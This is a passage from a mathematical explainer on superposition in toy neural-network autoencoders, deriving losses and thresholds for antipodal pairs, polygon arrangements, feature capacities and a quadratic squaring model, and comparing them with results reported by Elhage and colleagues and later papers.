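This makes a large difference for antipodal pairs. Thirty dimensions can hold thirty pairs, or sixty features. If a network stores sixty of 400 features as pairs and omits the rest, then at a density of 0.05 about twenty features are active on a typical input, but only about three of them are stored. Both members of at least one pair are active on only about 7% of inputs. On 97% of the inputs where a given pair is active at all, only one member is active. L_1 for a single pair is therefore a good guide, even though L_1 for the whole network describes inputs that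 almost never occur.

However, L_1 does not explain why features would form small groups. Thirty-one vectors in thirty dimensions can form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of the triangle, in which every vector has an overlap of −1/30 with every other. All the interference is negative, so L_1 is zero, just as it is for pairs. Any advantage of small groups must therefore come from the terms with several active features, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that having many features interfere at once could be very harmful. The reply thus relies on what they observed in trained networks and holds only where small groups form.

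In other networks, every feature overlaps slightly with many others. *The Persian Rug* (2024) analyses the toy model with a very large number of statistically identical features and treats the combined interference as random noise. This noise also disturbs the outputs of active features, an error that L_1 leaves out. When features are rare enough, the loss is roughly proportional to p²/r, where r is the number of hidden dimensions per feature.

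The ReLU can still be useful when several features are active and L_1 no longer applies. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for binary features, a suitable bias can identify exactly which features are active with high probability, even if the expected number of active features is of order m/log n. The feature vectors must be spread almost evenly over all directions and have small overlaps. Leaks from different active features then partly cancel, and their sum usually stays small enough for the bias to remove. Guaranteeing this for every possible pattern of active features, including those in which the leaks all add up, is harder. For unit vectors whose overlaps all have the smallest size that the Welch–Rankin bound allows, the guarantee covers up to about √m active features.

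## Two features in one dimension: when sharing pays and who shares

The smallest network in which features can share a dimension has two features and one hidden dimension. In a ReLU network, an antipodal pair has no loss when only one feature is active, so all of its loss comes from inputs where both are. A short integral gives that loss exactly, and comparing it with the loss from dropping a feature shows the density at which sharing starts to give the lower loss.

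### The loss of an antipodal pair

Let W = (1, −1) with zero biases. The hidden layer holds x_1 − x_2, and the two outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1).

Suppose both features are active, with x_1 = 0.9 and x_2 = 0.2. Output 1 is 0.7 and output 2 is 0, so each is 0.2 too low. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two activities.

For two independent activities, uniform on [0, 1], the smaller one exceeds t with probability (1 − t)². Its probability density at t is therefore 2(1 − t), and the average of its square is

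∫ 2(1 − t) t² dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Both features are active with probability p², so the loss of the pair is

p²(I_1 + I_2)/6

All of this is interference, whereas the loss from dropping a feature consists entirely of missing benefit.

### Sharing or dropping

If the network has to drop a feature, it should drop the less important one. With the best bias at the empty output, this costs I_2(p/3 − p²/4), where feature 2 is the less important. Let r = I_1/I_2 be the larger importance divided by the smaller. Sharing has the lower loss when

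p²(r + 1)/6 < p/3 − p²/4

which simplifies to

p < 4/(5 + 2r)

| Importance ratio r | Sharing wins below density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

Sharing is less beneficial when one feature is much more important than the other, because every collision adds error to the important feature, while the only gain is representing the less important one. For very rare features, sharing lowers the loss when the importance ratio r is below about 2/p, where p is the feature density. At a density of 0.01, sharing therefore lowers the loss even if one feature is almost 200 times as important as the other.

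Elhage and colleagues also compare closed-form losses for these arrangements, but the formulas are in a separate notebook, not in the paper. The threshold above is derived from the toy model's definitions, assuming independent features with equal density and uniform activity, a pair with vectors of length 1 and zero biases, and the best bias for a dropped feature.

Some of these assumptions matter a lot. Edmonds (2024), in *Random Superposition*, a rough draft by a mathematician, makes the same comparison for features that are either 0 or 1, in a network without biases. When both features are active, both outputs are 0 instead of 1, so the pair has an expected error of 2p². Dropping one feature has an expected error of p. Sharing therefore wins below a density of 1/2. The same calculation for the other combinations gives these thresholds at equal importance:

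| Activity when a feature is on | No bias | Best bias for the dropped feature |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 1 | 4/7 |
| Always 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A bias lowers the threshold because it reduces the loss from dropping a feature. Fixing every active feature's value at 1 also lowers it, because every collision happens at full strength. When active values are uniformly distributed, the smaller of the two colliding values determines the error, and it is often small.

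### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues drew a phase diagram for the two-feature network, similar to the maps physicists use to show which state a substance takes at each temperature and pressure. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, then varied the importance of the second, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10 on one axis and the density of both features from 1 to 0.01 on the other. At each point they trained ten ReLU models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The colour of the point shows whether the extra feature was missing, shared the dimension or occupied it alone.

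Toy Models of Superposition also draws a second map from theory, by choosing the arrangement with the lowest loss at each point from three options: W = (1, 0), W = (0, 1) and W = (1, −1). According to the threshold formula, the more important feature should take the dimension at densities above 4/7, leaving the other unrepresented. Below 4/7, a region of sharing opens around equal importance and widens as density falls. At a density of 0.3, the two features share the dimension when the extra feature's importance is between about 0.24 and 4.2. Below a density of 0.16, they share it across the whole range of importance from 0.1 to 10.

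Elhage and colleagues report abrupt changes on both maps. In the theoretical map, they occur because two loss curves cross. At equal importance, dropping a feature and sharing the dimension both give a loss of about 0.109 at a density of 4/7. The option with the lower loss changes at that point, so the best arrangement switches between (1, 0) and (1, −1) without passing through anything in between. The lowest achievable loss is continuous there, but its slope drops from 0.38 to 0.05 as density rises through 4/7. Physicists call this a first-order phase change.

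However, a choice from a fixed list always switches abruptly, so the theoretical map alone can't show that a network with adjustable weights does the same. In a short conference talk, *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, Gerraty (2023) removes part of this limitation by letting both weights vary freely and calculating the exact loss for every W, for two equally important features and a network without biases.

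Apart from mirror images, he finds two local minima, which are weight settings that no small change improves. In one, the weights have opposite signs and equal length. The squared length is (3 + 5S)/(2 + 6S), which is above 1 for any sparsity S between 0 and 1. The extra length makes up for some of the value that features lose in collisions. In the other minimum, W is about (0.71, 0.71), and both outputs return the average of the two activities. Its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as the loss from dropping a feature when the network has a bias. The losses match because the two features have the same mean, so the errors, (x_1 − x_2)/2 and its negative, average to zero without a bias.

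The two minima have equal loss at S = (3 + 4√14)/43 ≈ 0.418, or a density of about 0.582. This is close to 4/7 ≈ 0.571, and the difference comes entirely from the adjustable length of the antipodal pair. Both minima exist at every sparsity between 0 and 1, and a network cannot move gradually from one to the other as the data change. The abrupt change here is therefore not a result of comparing a fixed list of candidates.

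Because there are two minima, training can also end in the worse one. That may explain some of the noise in *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization*, a blog post that repeats the two-feature experiment without biases. The post describes its trained map as quite noisy, and as close to the theoretical map but not a perfect match. The theoretical map is incomplete, because it compares (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0) but leaves out (0.71, 0.71). Among the four solutions it compares, sharing has the lowest loss at every density below 1 when importance is equal, whereas Gerraty's calculation gives a density limit of 0.582.

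The post's main question is what happens under weight decay, a common training method that adds a penalty λ(w_1² + w_2²) to the loss. The penalty is 2λ for an antipodal pair, λ for one stored feature and zero for none. Its size does not depend on density, but the benefit of storing a feature shrinks as the feature becomes rarer. Very sparse features are therefore no longer the best candidates for sharing. With equal importance and λ = 0.05, the losses of the post's four arrangements rank as follows:

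- below a density of 0.15, storing nothing is best;
- between 0.15 and about 0.18, storing one feature is best;
- between about 0.18 and 0.82, sharing is best;
- above 0.82, storing one feature is best again.

When λ exceeds 1/12, sharing is not the best of the four at any density. The post's maps also show the region of sharing shrinking as λ grows, while a region of empty networks spreads from the sparse end.

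### Sharing beyond the threshold

The threshold 4/(5 + 2r) comes from comparing optimal dropping with an antipodal pair whose lengths and biases have not been optimized. If feature 2 has no weight, the network can do no better than store feature 1 perfectly and use the best constant for feature 2. Changing the antipodal pair's lengths and biases, however, can often reduce its loss. Sharing therefore beats dropping below the threshold, and an adjusted form of sharing may still beat it above the threshold.

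When the two features are equally important, the linear model with W = (0.71, −0.71) and a bias of p/2 at each output has the same loss as dropping one feature. Output 1 is then (x_1 − x_2 + p)/2, which is negative whenever x_2 exceeds x_1 by more than p. Such inputs occur at every density below 1. The correct output is never negative, so adding a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, always reduces the error on these inputs. In a ReLU network with biases, dropping one of two equally important features is therefore never the best solution unless the features are always active.

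The advantage is small on dense data. At a density of 0.6, just above the threshold, the loss is 0.110 when a feature is dropped, 0.120 with the plain pair (1, −1), and about 0.106 with the shorter pair and biases. At a density of 0.8, the shorter pair's loss is only about 0.3% lower than the loss from dropping a feature, which would be hard to see in a handful of trained models.

Something similar happens when importance is unequal. For r = 10 and p = 0.16, with the smaller importance set to 1, dropping the less important feature and using the plain pair both give a loss of 0.0469. Shortening the less important feature's vector from 1 to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.0445, even with zero biases. This reduces interference with the more important feature, though the less important one loses some of its own value. The formula therefore gives the rough shape of the sharing region, but trained networks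 should share at somewhat higher densities than it predicts.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues repeated the experiment with three features and two hidden dimensions. They gave two features importance 1 and varied the third's importance, q. With two hidden dimensions, the network maps at least one direction of the three-dimensional input to zero, and they label four candidate solutions by this lost direction. For example, if the lost direction is (0, 1, 1), features 2 and 3 cancel when they are equally active, so they form an antipodal pair.

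The loss of each candidate follows from the two formulas above:

| Lost direction | Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | The third feature is missing | q(p/3 − p²/4) |
| (1, 0, 0) | One of the other two is missing | p/3 − p²/4 |
| (0, 1, 1) | The third feature shares with one of the others | p²(1 + q)/6 |
| (1, 1, 0) | The other two share | p²/3 |

If q is below 1, the third feature is either missing or shares a dimension, and the boundary between these cases is the same as before, with r = 1/q. If q is above 1, the third feature always has its own dimension. The other two then share a dimension below a density of 4/7, and one of them is missing above it, regardless of the exact value of q.

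Whenever sharing is best, the two least important features share. The pair's loss increases with the sum of its members' importances, so the total loss is lowest when the most important feature has its own dimension. The LessWrong post *toy models of superposition simplified by hand* arrives at the same arrangement by constructing the weights directly. If feature 1 matters most and needs a direction at right angles to both others, the other two can only be stored in the plane as an antipodal pair.

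Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth candidate, the one that loses (1, 1, 1) and stores all three features as a triangle. Like an antipodal pair with a separate third feature, the triangle has no loss when one feature is active. When two are active, its overlaps are weaker (−1/2 instead of −1), but every pair of features now interferes. With vectors of length 1, zero biases and equal importance, the triangle's loss is

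p²(3 + p)/8

which is higher than p²/3 at every density. For rare features, adjusting lengths and biases does not reverse this, because it changes either loss only by amounts of order p³ or smaller. Adding the plain triangle to the list would therefore leave the map unchanged around equal importance. Elhage and colleagues do suggest elsewhere in the paper that an equilateral triangle is the best way to store three equally important, equally sparse features in a plane. These formulas don't support that for rare features, although denser features, for which lengths and biases matter more, could still favour the triangle.

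### Half a dimension at a time

With more features, the same losses apply as long as every stored feature either has its own dimension or belongs to an antipodal pair. If all densities are equal, the total loss is a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature:

| Room for feature i | Its contribution to the loss |
|---|---|
| A whole dimension | 0 |
| Half a dimension, in an antipodal pair | I_i p²/6 |
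| None | I_i(p/3 − p²/4) |

A feature's contribution to the loss does not depend on which feature it shares a dimension with, so importance determines which features share but not how they are paired. Four sharing features can form two pairs in three ways, and all three give the same loss.

The best arrangement assigns each half-dimension to the feature for which it reduces the loss most. A feature's first half-dimension reduces the loss by I_i(p/3 − 5p²/12), and its second reduces it by a further I_i p²/6. The first reduction is 2/p − 5/2 times the second, and this ratio is also the importance ratio at the sharing threshold. At a density of 0.3, it is about 4.2, so a feature keeps a dimension to itself only if it is more than about 4.2 times as important as the most important feature left out.

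For the experiment with twenty features, five dimensions and importances 0.7^i, this rule makes definite predictions:

| Density | Features with their own dimension | Features in pairs | Features missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| below 0.07 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The features with their own dimension are always the most important ones. The fifth and sixth features should form the first pair, at a density of about 0.51. This agrees with Edmonds's observation that antipodal pairs appear in the trained networks between densities of 1 and 0.3, though that interval is too wide for a strict test. Elhage and colleagues also saw the predicted order, with sharing starting among less important features and reaching the most important ones last. The rule cannot describe the sparsest networks, which store more features than pairs can hold.

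A smaller example from Elhage and colleagues, a network with five features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions, shows where the rule stops working. Trained on dense data, the network stored the two most important features at right angles. At a density of 0.2, it stored the four most important as two antipodal pairs and omitted the fifth. The rule predicts this if the most important feature is less than 7.5 times as important as the fourth. At a density of 0.1, the network stored all five as a pentagon, an arrangement the rule does not cover.

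### Unequal densities

If features i and j have different densities, both are active with probability p_i p_j, and the loss of the pair becomes

p_i p_j (I_i + I_j)/6

Which features share a dimension now affects the loss. Suppose a model has two hidden dimensions and four features of importance 1, with densities 0.2, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.01. Each pair of features that shares a dimension has a loss of p_i p_j/3, where p_i and p_j are their densities.

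| Pairs | Sum of p_i p_j | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 with 0.1, and 0.02 with 0.01 | 0.0202 | 0.0067 |
| 0.2 with 0.02, and 0.1 with 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 0.2 with 0.01, and 0.1 with 0.02 | 0.0040 | 0.0013 |

The loss is lowest when the most frequent feature shares a dimension with the rarest. Pairing the two most frequent features gives about five times as much loss, almost all of it from that pair.

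This ordering holds for any four densities a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d. Moving from the first arrangement in the table to the second reduces the sum of products by (a − d)(b − c), and moving from the second to the third reduces it by (a − b)(c − d). Neither amount is negative. With more features, repeating these exchanges pairs the most frequent feature with the rarest, the second most frequent with the second rarest, and so on.

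The rule of pairing each frequent feature with a rare one applies only when all the features have to share. If the same four features had three dimensions, only one pair would have to share, and the best pair would be the two rarest features, with a loss of less than 0.0001. Frequent features should keep their own dimensions as long as there is room.

The linear model can favour the opposite pairing. Suppose there are two dimensions and four features, two of each kind from the earlier example. Two are always active and have importance 0.37, and the other two have density 0.1 and importance 1.

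| Pairs | Linear loss | ReLU loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature with another of its own kind | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Each frequent feature with a rare one | 0.189 | 0.046 |

The mixed pairs do badly in the linear model because the frequent feature adds error to the output of its rare, important partner on every input. In the ReLU model, it adds no error when the rare feature is inactive, so the two features interfere only on the one input in ten where both are active. Two frequent features interfere on every input, which makes them the worst pair.

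The phase diagrams don't test these predictions about partners, because Elhage and colleagues gave all features the same density at each point. With equal densities, the predicted loss is the same for every choice of partner.

### When features are not independent

Guo and colleagues make a more general comparison in an appendix. They start from a network that stores m features in m dimensions without overlap, and add feature m + 1 as the opposite of feature m. All features are equally important. Storing the extra feature reduces the loss by the full price of omission derived in the first section, while the new interference between features m and m + 1 adds

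p_{m,m+1} × E[ (ReLU(v_m − v_{m+1}) − v_m)² + (ReLU(v_{m+1} − v_m) − v_{m+1})² ]

where p_{m,m+1} is the probability that both features are active and E is the average over their activities, v_m and v_{m+1}, when they are. As before, each of the two errors equals the smaller activity, so the average is twice the mean square of the smaller activity. For uniform activity on [0, 1] it is 1/3, which returns the formula for an antipodal pair with importance 1.

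For independent features with a small density p, adding an antipodal partner reduces the loss by an amount proportional to p and adds interference loss proportional to p². Guo and colleagues conclude that a network without overlap is never optimal in this case, because adding one such partner improves it. One better arrangement is enough for this conclusion, so the argument does not show that antipodal pairs are the best form of overlap.

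The probability p_{m,m+1} also makes it possible to drop the assumption of independence. If two features are never active together, they can share a dimension with no loss at all, however frequent each one is. If they tend to be active together, sharing becomes more expensive. For two features of density p, with uniform activities that are independent once both features are active, sharing beats dropping when

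p_{m,m+1} < p − 3p²/4

At a density of 0.1, this means that when one feature is active, the other must be active less than 92.5% of the time, compared with 10% if they were independent. Even strongly associated features can therefore be worth pairing if the only alternative is to leave one out and output a constant. A network with more features usually has better options, since each feature can be paired with one that is seldom active at the same time. For independent features with equal importance, minimising p_i p_j gives such pairs. When features are correlated, the joint probability replaces that product, and a rare feature is no longer a good partner for a frequent one if the rare feature occurs only when the frequent one does.

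## Many identical features, and one that differs

Antipodal pairs can store four features in two dimensions. With a fifth feature, the network must either leave one out or accept positive overlaps, which add loss even when only one feature is active. If the five features are identical, the two options have almost the same loss, so a small change in the data or the biases can determine which is lower.

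### Five features in two dimensions

Take five features of importance 1 and equal density, with zero biases, and count only inputs with one active feature. A regular pentagon spaces five vectors of length 1 at 72 degrees. Each feature has two neighbours, with an overlap of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and two features further away, with an overlap of cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative interference. That leaves ten leaks, two from each feature, so

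L_1 = 10 cos²(72°)/3 ≈ 0.318

The pentagon's loss is all interference. Two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature missing have no interference, but the missing feature adds 1/3 to the loss. The pentagon's loss is less than 5% lower than that.

Now let the fifth feature be rarer than the others, with its density a fraction r of theirs. Leaving it out then adds only r/3. The pentagon's loss falls much less, because the density of the sender determines how often a leak occurs, and the fifth feature sends only two of the ten leaks. The other four features send the remaining eight, including two into the fifth feature's output. The pentagon has the higher loss when

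(8 + 2r) cos²(72°) > r

which means r below about 0.94. By this calculation, a feature only 6% rarer than the others should already be left out.

### Making one feature rarer

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this case, with all importances at 1, four densities at 0.05 and the fifth density varied. Equal densities gave a regular pentagon. When the fifth feature was more frequent than the others, their vectors moved away from its vector, and when it was rarer, they moved towards it. The pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, with the fifth feature's vector at zero, only when that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others (r ≈ 0.4).

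The pentagon thus persists much longer than the calculation suggests. It can bend to reduce the loss, but the reduction seems too small to explain this. An overlap between the rare feature and a neighbour adds less loss than an overlap between two common features, so the network benefits from moving the neighbours closer to the rare feature. At r = 0.5, the best angles are about 68 degrees on either side of the rare feature and 74.5 degrees elsewhere. These angles lower L_1 only from 0.286 to 0.280, which is still well above the 0.167 added by leaving the feature out.

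Biases help much more. The best regular pentagon for L_1, which Chen and colleagues calculated, has vectors of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28. The overlap between neighbours is now 0.42, but the bias removes the leak until the sender's activity reaches two thirds, and leaves only 0.14 at full activity. The bias also makes each active feature's own output less accurate. That output is zero for activities below 0.21, too low from there up to 0.76, and too high above that. L_1 falls from 0.318 to 0.079, of which 0.057 is feature-benefit loss and 0.022 is interference. Overlap still causes the feature-benefit loss, because the bias that suppresses the leak also distorts the feature's own output.

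With this length and bias, two pairs have a lower L_1 than the pentagon only when r is below 0.20, which is now lower than the observed threshold. L_1 leaves out inputs with several active features, which by a rough calculation contribute nearly two thirds of the pentagon's full loss at a density of 0.05. These inputs add less to the loss of two pairs, so including them raises the threshold to about 0.34.

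| Pentagon | Inputs counted | Two pairs have lower loss below |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1, zero biases | One active feature | r = 0.94 |
| Best length and bias for L_1 | One active feature | r = 0.20 |
| Same length and bias | All, at density 0.05 | r ≈ 0.34 |
| Trained networks | All, at density 0.05 | r ≈ 0.4 |

The last two rows match closely but not exactly. Bending would lower the pentagon's loss a little further, so the calculated threshold should be somewhat below 0.34. The observed threshold is also approximate, and training may not always have found the best pentagon.

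Elhage and colleagues warn anyone repeating the experiment that models with two hidden dimensions are much harder to train than models with even three, and that gradient descent has trouble moving from one geometry to another. They trained each model several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. If the worse results are included and losses are plotted against the odd feature's density, pentagons and paired solutions form two separate curves, which cross where the best solution changes. The collapse is therefore a first-order phase change, like the switch between dropping and sharing in the two-feature network.

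### Polygons when one feature is always active

Chen and colleagues trained networks on inputs with exactly one active feature, chosen at random. The total loss on such data is L_1 divided by the number of features, so inputs with several active features cannot affect the comparison.

They derive the loss in closed form. Write s_i for ‖W_i‖² and a_ij for the overlap W_i·W_j. If every stored feature has a bias between −s_i and 0, then at equal importance

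3L_1 = Σ_i [ (1 − s_i)² − 3(1 − s_i)b_i + 3b_i² + b_i³/s_i² + b_i³/s_i ] + Σ (a_ij + b_j)³/a_ij

where the second sum covers the ordered pairs i ≠ j whose leak exceeds the bias, so that a_ij + b_j is positive. The first sum is the feature-benefit term. With zero bias it reduces to (1 − s_i)², as in the linear model. The terms containing b_i³ account for weak activities, where the bias sets the output to zero. A missing feature with zero or negative bias contributes 1 to 3L_1.

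In two hidden dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight vertices are critical points of this loss (points where its gradient is zero) if the length and bias have the right values. The formula then gives each polygon's loss.

| Vertices | Length | Bias | Output is zero below activity | Feature-benefit term | Interference term | L_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
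| 5 | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.079 |
| 6 | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.35 | 0.214 | 0.075 | 0.289 |
| 7 | 1.45 | −0.97 | 0.46 | 0.441 | 0.142 | 0.583 |
| 8 | 1.55 | −1.29 | 0.54 | 0.710 | 0.214 | 0.924 |

As the polygon gains vertices, neighbouring vectors overlap more and the network needs stronger biases. In an octagon, the output is zero for more than half of the activity range. Adding a fifth vertex raises the loss by 0.08, a sixth by 0.21, a seventh by 0.29 and an eighth by 0.34. Leaving a feature out adds 0.33, so a network with eight features has a slightly lower loss with a heptagon and one missing feature than with a regular octagon.

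The pattern changes beyond eight features. Chen and colleagues searched for solutions in which all n features form a regular polygon, for every n from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of four, and found none. They conjecture that such polygons are still critical points when n is a multiple of four.

### The order in which training visits the polygons

For six features in two dimensions, the hexagon has the lowest loss in the table's terms, since a pentagon and one missing feature have 0.079 + 0.333 = 0.412. Whether training finds the hexagon is a separate matter. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 inputs with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of inputs. The loss often stayed nearly constant for a long time, then dropped suddenly to another plateau, and the plateaus matched the critical points they had calculated. The longest sequence of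 transitions they report goes through four solutions:

| Solution | L_1 |
|---|---|
| Square with one output switched off by a large negative bias; two features missing | 0.917 |
| Square; two features missing | 0.625 |
| Pentagon; one feature missing, with a negative bias | 0.412 |
| Pentagon; one feature missing, with a positive bias | 0.371 |
| Hexagon (never reached in training) | 0.289 |

In the first solution both missing features have a small positive bias, and in the second only one does. This bias is the best constant guess, which is 1/12 for six features, and it reduces the loss by 0.042 for each missing feature that has it.

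Some runs ended much higher, at squares with one or two outputs switched off and an L_1 of 1 or 1.33. Storing more features would lower these networks' loss, but an output that is always zero produces no gradient for training to follow. The starting point also matters, and in one set of 30 runs Chen and colleagues deliberately started the networks close to a square so that they would pass through solutions with high loss. Only a minority of those runs made any transition. The same plateaus dominated in another set of 400 runs that started from more varied weights.

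No run went from the pentagon to the hexagon. The hexagon does appear in samples of weights from the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution that favours weights that fit the training set well and were plausible beforehand. With fewer than about 600 training inputs, most samples are pentagons, and with more than about 700, most are hexagons. A pentagon leaves the sixth feature's two weights and its bias largely free, so many more weight settings produce a pentagon than produce a hexagon. More training data increases the influence of the loss, until the hexagon's better fit outweighs the pentagon's larger number of settings. The theoretical estimate for the switch is 601 inputs.

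Elhage and colleagues remark that models will not embed six independent features as a hexagon. When only one feature is active at a time, the hexagon has a lower loss than a pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature, so its absence from trained networks does not show that the loss rules it out. On denser data, inputs with several active features might also disfavor the hexagon.

### Four hundred features in thirty dimensions

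Two hidden dimensions allow few arrangements of features, so Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 identical, independent features and 30 hidden dimensions at many sparsities. They estimated the number of stored features by summing ‖W_i‖² over all features, since each contributes about 1 if stored and 0 if not. Dividing the 30 dimensions by this number gives the average number of dimensions per stored feature.

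As the data become sparser, this average falls from 1, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. At the second plateau, the network stores about 60 features in antipodal pairs. The interference term explains this plateau, because at most 2m features can be stored without positive overlaps.

The loss formulas also give an estimate of the plateau's width. The plain antipodal pair has a lower loss than dropping a feature when the density is below 4/7. For five identical features, a rough calculation with suitable lengths and biases gives a pentagon a lower loss than two pairs below a density of about 0.2. Between these densities, pairs do better than either alternative. The five-feature networks described earlier fit this estimate, with pairs at a density of 0.2 and a pentagon at 0.1, though their features differed in importance.

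### Why capacities cluster

The average hides differences between features. When Elhage and colleagues plotted each feature's capacity separately, the values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, and at 0 for missing features. Each non-zero value corresponds to a regular arrangement of a few vectors.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) derives these fractions from a simple condition. Suppose k vectors of length 1 are spread evenly over d dimensions, in the sense that the squares of their projections onto any direction add up to the same number. That number has to be k/d, because the squared lengths add up to k and are shared equally among d dimensions. Projecting onto W_i itself gives

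Σ_j (W_i·W_j)² = k/d

The denominator of the capacity formula is k/d and the numerator is 1, so every feature in the group has capacity d/k. Lengthening all the vectors by the same factor to compensate for a bias does not change this capacity.

| Capacity | Arrangement | Features per dimension | L_1 at length 1 and zero bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron, 4 features in 3 dimensions | 1.33 | 0 |
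| 2/3 | Triangle, 3 in 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Antipodal pair, 2 in 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon, 5 in 2 | 2.5 | 0.318 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism, 8 in 3 | 2.67 | 0.694 |

Capacity alone doesn't identify the shape. As *Spectral Superposition* points out, a cube also places eight features in three dimensions with a capacity of 3/8 each, yet the trained networks form square antiprisms, which are cubes with one face twisted by 45 degrees. The interference term explains why. The squares of all the overlaps add up to the same total in both shapes, so the two would have equal interference in the linear model. In the ReLU model only positive overlaps count, and twisting the face moves some of the total from positive overlaps to negative ones, which lowers L_1 from 0.889 for the cube to 0.694 for the antiprism.

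The clusters at 3/4 and 2/3 are harder to explain. Tetrahedra, triangles and pairs all have no interference when one feature is active, but pairs store the most features per dimension, so L_1 alone would always be lowest for pairs. Inputs with two active features give the larger groups an advantage, because their overlaps are weaker. For rare features, the loss per feature is about 0.167p² in a pair, 0.125p² in a triangle and 0.093p² in a tetrahedron. With vectors of length 1 and zero biases, though, this advantage is never large enough to give triangles or tetrahedra the lowest loss. Giving each stored feature its own dimension is better than either shape at densities above 4/7, and pairs are better than either below 4/7. So either these shapes depend on adjusted lengths and biases, which matter more on dense data, or training does not always reach the best arrangement.

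Elhage and colleagues call the geometry "too elegant to be true" in some ways and think there is a good chance that it is at least partly specific to the toy model.

### Why features form separate groups

In thirty dimensions, the vectors form small groups at right angles to one another, rather than one large arrangement in which every feature overlaps with every other. Some familiar solids also split into such groups. Five electrons on a sphere, for example, form a triangular bipyramid, which consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles to it. Elhage and colleagues found triangles at a capacity of 2/3 and pairs at 1/2, with no cluster at 3/5, the capacity each feature would have if all five shared the bipyramid's three dimensions equally. A pentagonal bipyramid similarly separates into a pentagon and a pair.

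L_1 cannot explain the small groups, since it is also zero for the regular simplex of 31 features in 30 dimensions described earlier. The arrangement to compare with the simplex gives 29 of those features their own dimensions and stores the other two as an antipodal pair in the remaining dimension.

With exactly two active features, the arrangements still have almost equal squared error. The total over all possible pairs of active features is 0.333 for the antipodal pair and 0.339 for the simplex. These totals are close because the simplex has far more overlaps, but each is much weaker.

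The difference appears when three or more features are active. In the simplex, every active feature lowers the output of every other active feature. These reductions add up before the loss squares them, so two equal reductions at one output cause four times the squared error of one. In the arrangement with one pair, only one feature can interfere with a given output, so reductions cannot add up. At a density of 0.05, with vectors of length 1 and zero biases, the loss is about 0.0008 for the arrangement with one pair and 0.0017 for the simplex. This supports the explanation that Elhage and colleagues suggested for the small groups.

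The losses of separate groups add up, so the best kind of group depends on the density rather than on the total number of dimensions. This also explains why Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubles the number of stored features, and that the number of available features hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of dimensions.

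## A quadratic model: the split written as an allocation of capacity

The autoencoders described so far only store features in the hidden layer and must reconstruct each one at the output. Scherlis and colleagues built a small network that computes something from its features. Its loss also splits into feature benefit and interference, and this split is exact at every sparsity. The split also yields the best weights for any number of features, because minimizing the loss reduces to dividing capacity among them. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it holds, and the capacities in a network with m neurons add up to at most m.

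### Computing squares with too few neurons

The network receives n features and has to output a single number,

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

where the coefficients v_i are positive and fixed in advance. With n neurons that square their inputs, the task would be easy, since each neuron could handle one feature. But the network has only m neurons, with m smaller than n. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of all the features, and the output adds up these squares and a bias:

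ỹ = ‖Wx‖² + b

Multiplying this out gives

ỹ = Σ_i ‖W_i‖² x_i² + Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j) x_i x_j + b

The entries of WᵀW have much the same roles as in the autoencoder. A diagonal entry is the network's coefficient on x_i², and it should equal v_i. An off-diagonal entry adds a term in the product x_i x_j, which the target does not contain. Scherlis and colleagues call the resulting errors "hallucinated correlations", because the output correlates with x_i x_j although the target does not.

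Take two features with v_1 = v_2 = 1 and one neuron with W = (1, −1). The neuron returns

(x_1 − x_2)² = x_1² + x_2² − 2x_1x_2

This is correct whenever at most one feature is active. If both are active, the answer is off by 2x_1x_2. With W = (1, 1), the error has the same size and the opposite sign, so the sign of an overlap doesn't affect the loss, as in the linear model.

To derive the loss, assume that the features are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. (They can therefore be negative, unlike those of the toy autoencoder.) Let d_i = ‖W_i‖² − v_i be the error in the coefficient of x_i². The best bias cancels the average error, which leaves

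ỹ − y = Σ_i d_i (x_i² − 1) + Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j) x_i x_j

Now square this and average over inputs. Every product of two different terms contains an independent factor with mean zero, so only the squares survive. The average of (x_i² − 1)² is k − 1, where k is the average of x_i⁴. The product x_i x_j appears twice in the second sum, once for each order, so its full coefficient is 2W_i·W_j, and its own average square is 1. The loss is therefore

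L = (k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

The number k is the kurtosis, the fourth moment of a feature scaled to variance 1. It is high when a feature is usually near its mean and occasionally far from it. A Gaussian feature has k = 3.

The coefficient v_i serves as the feature's importance, but it enters the loss differently from I_i in the autoencoder. Omitting feature i adds (k − 1)v_i², so doubling v_i quadruples the loss from omission. The coefficient also sets the length that the feature vector should have, whereas every feature in the autoencoder should have length 1. The interference term has no importance weights, because the model has only one output and the error doesn't belong to any particular feature.

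### Why sparsity makes interference cheap

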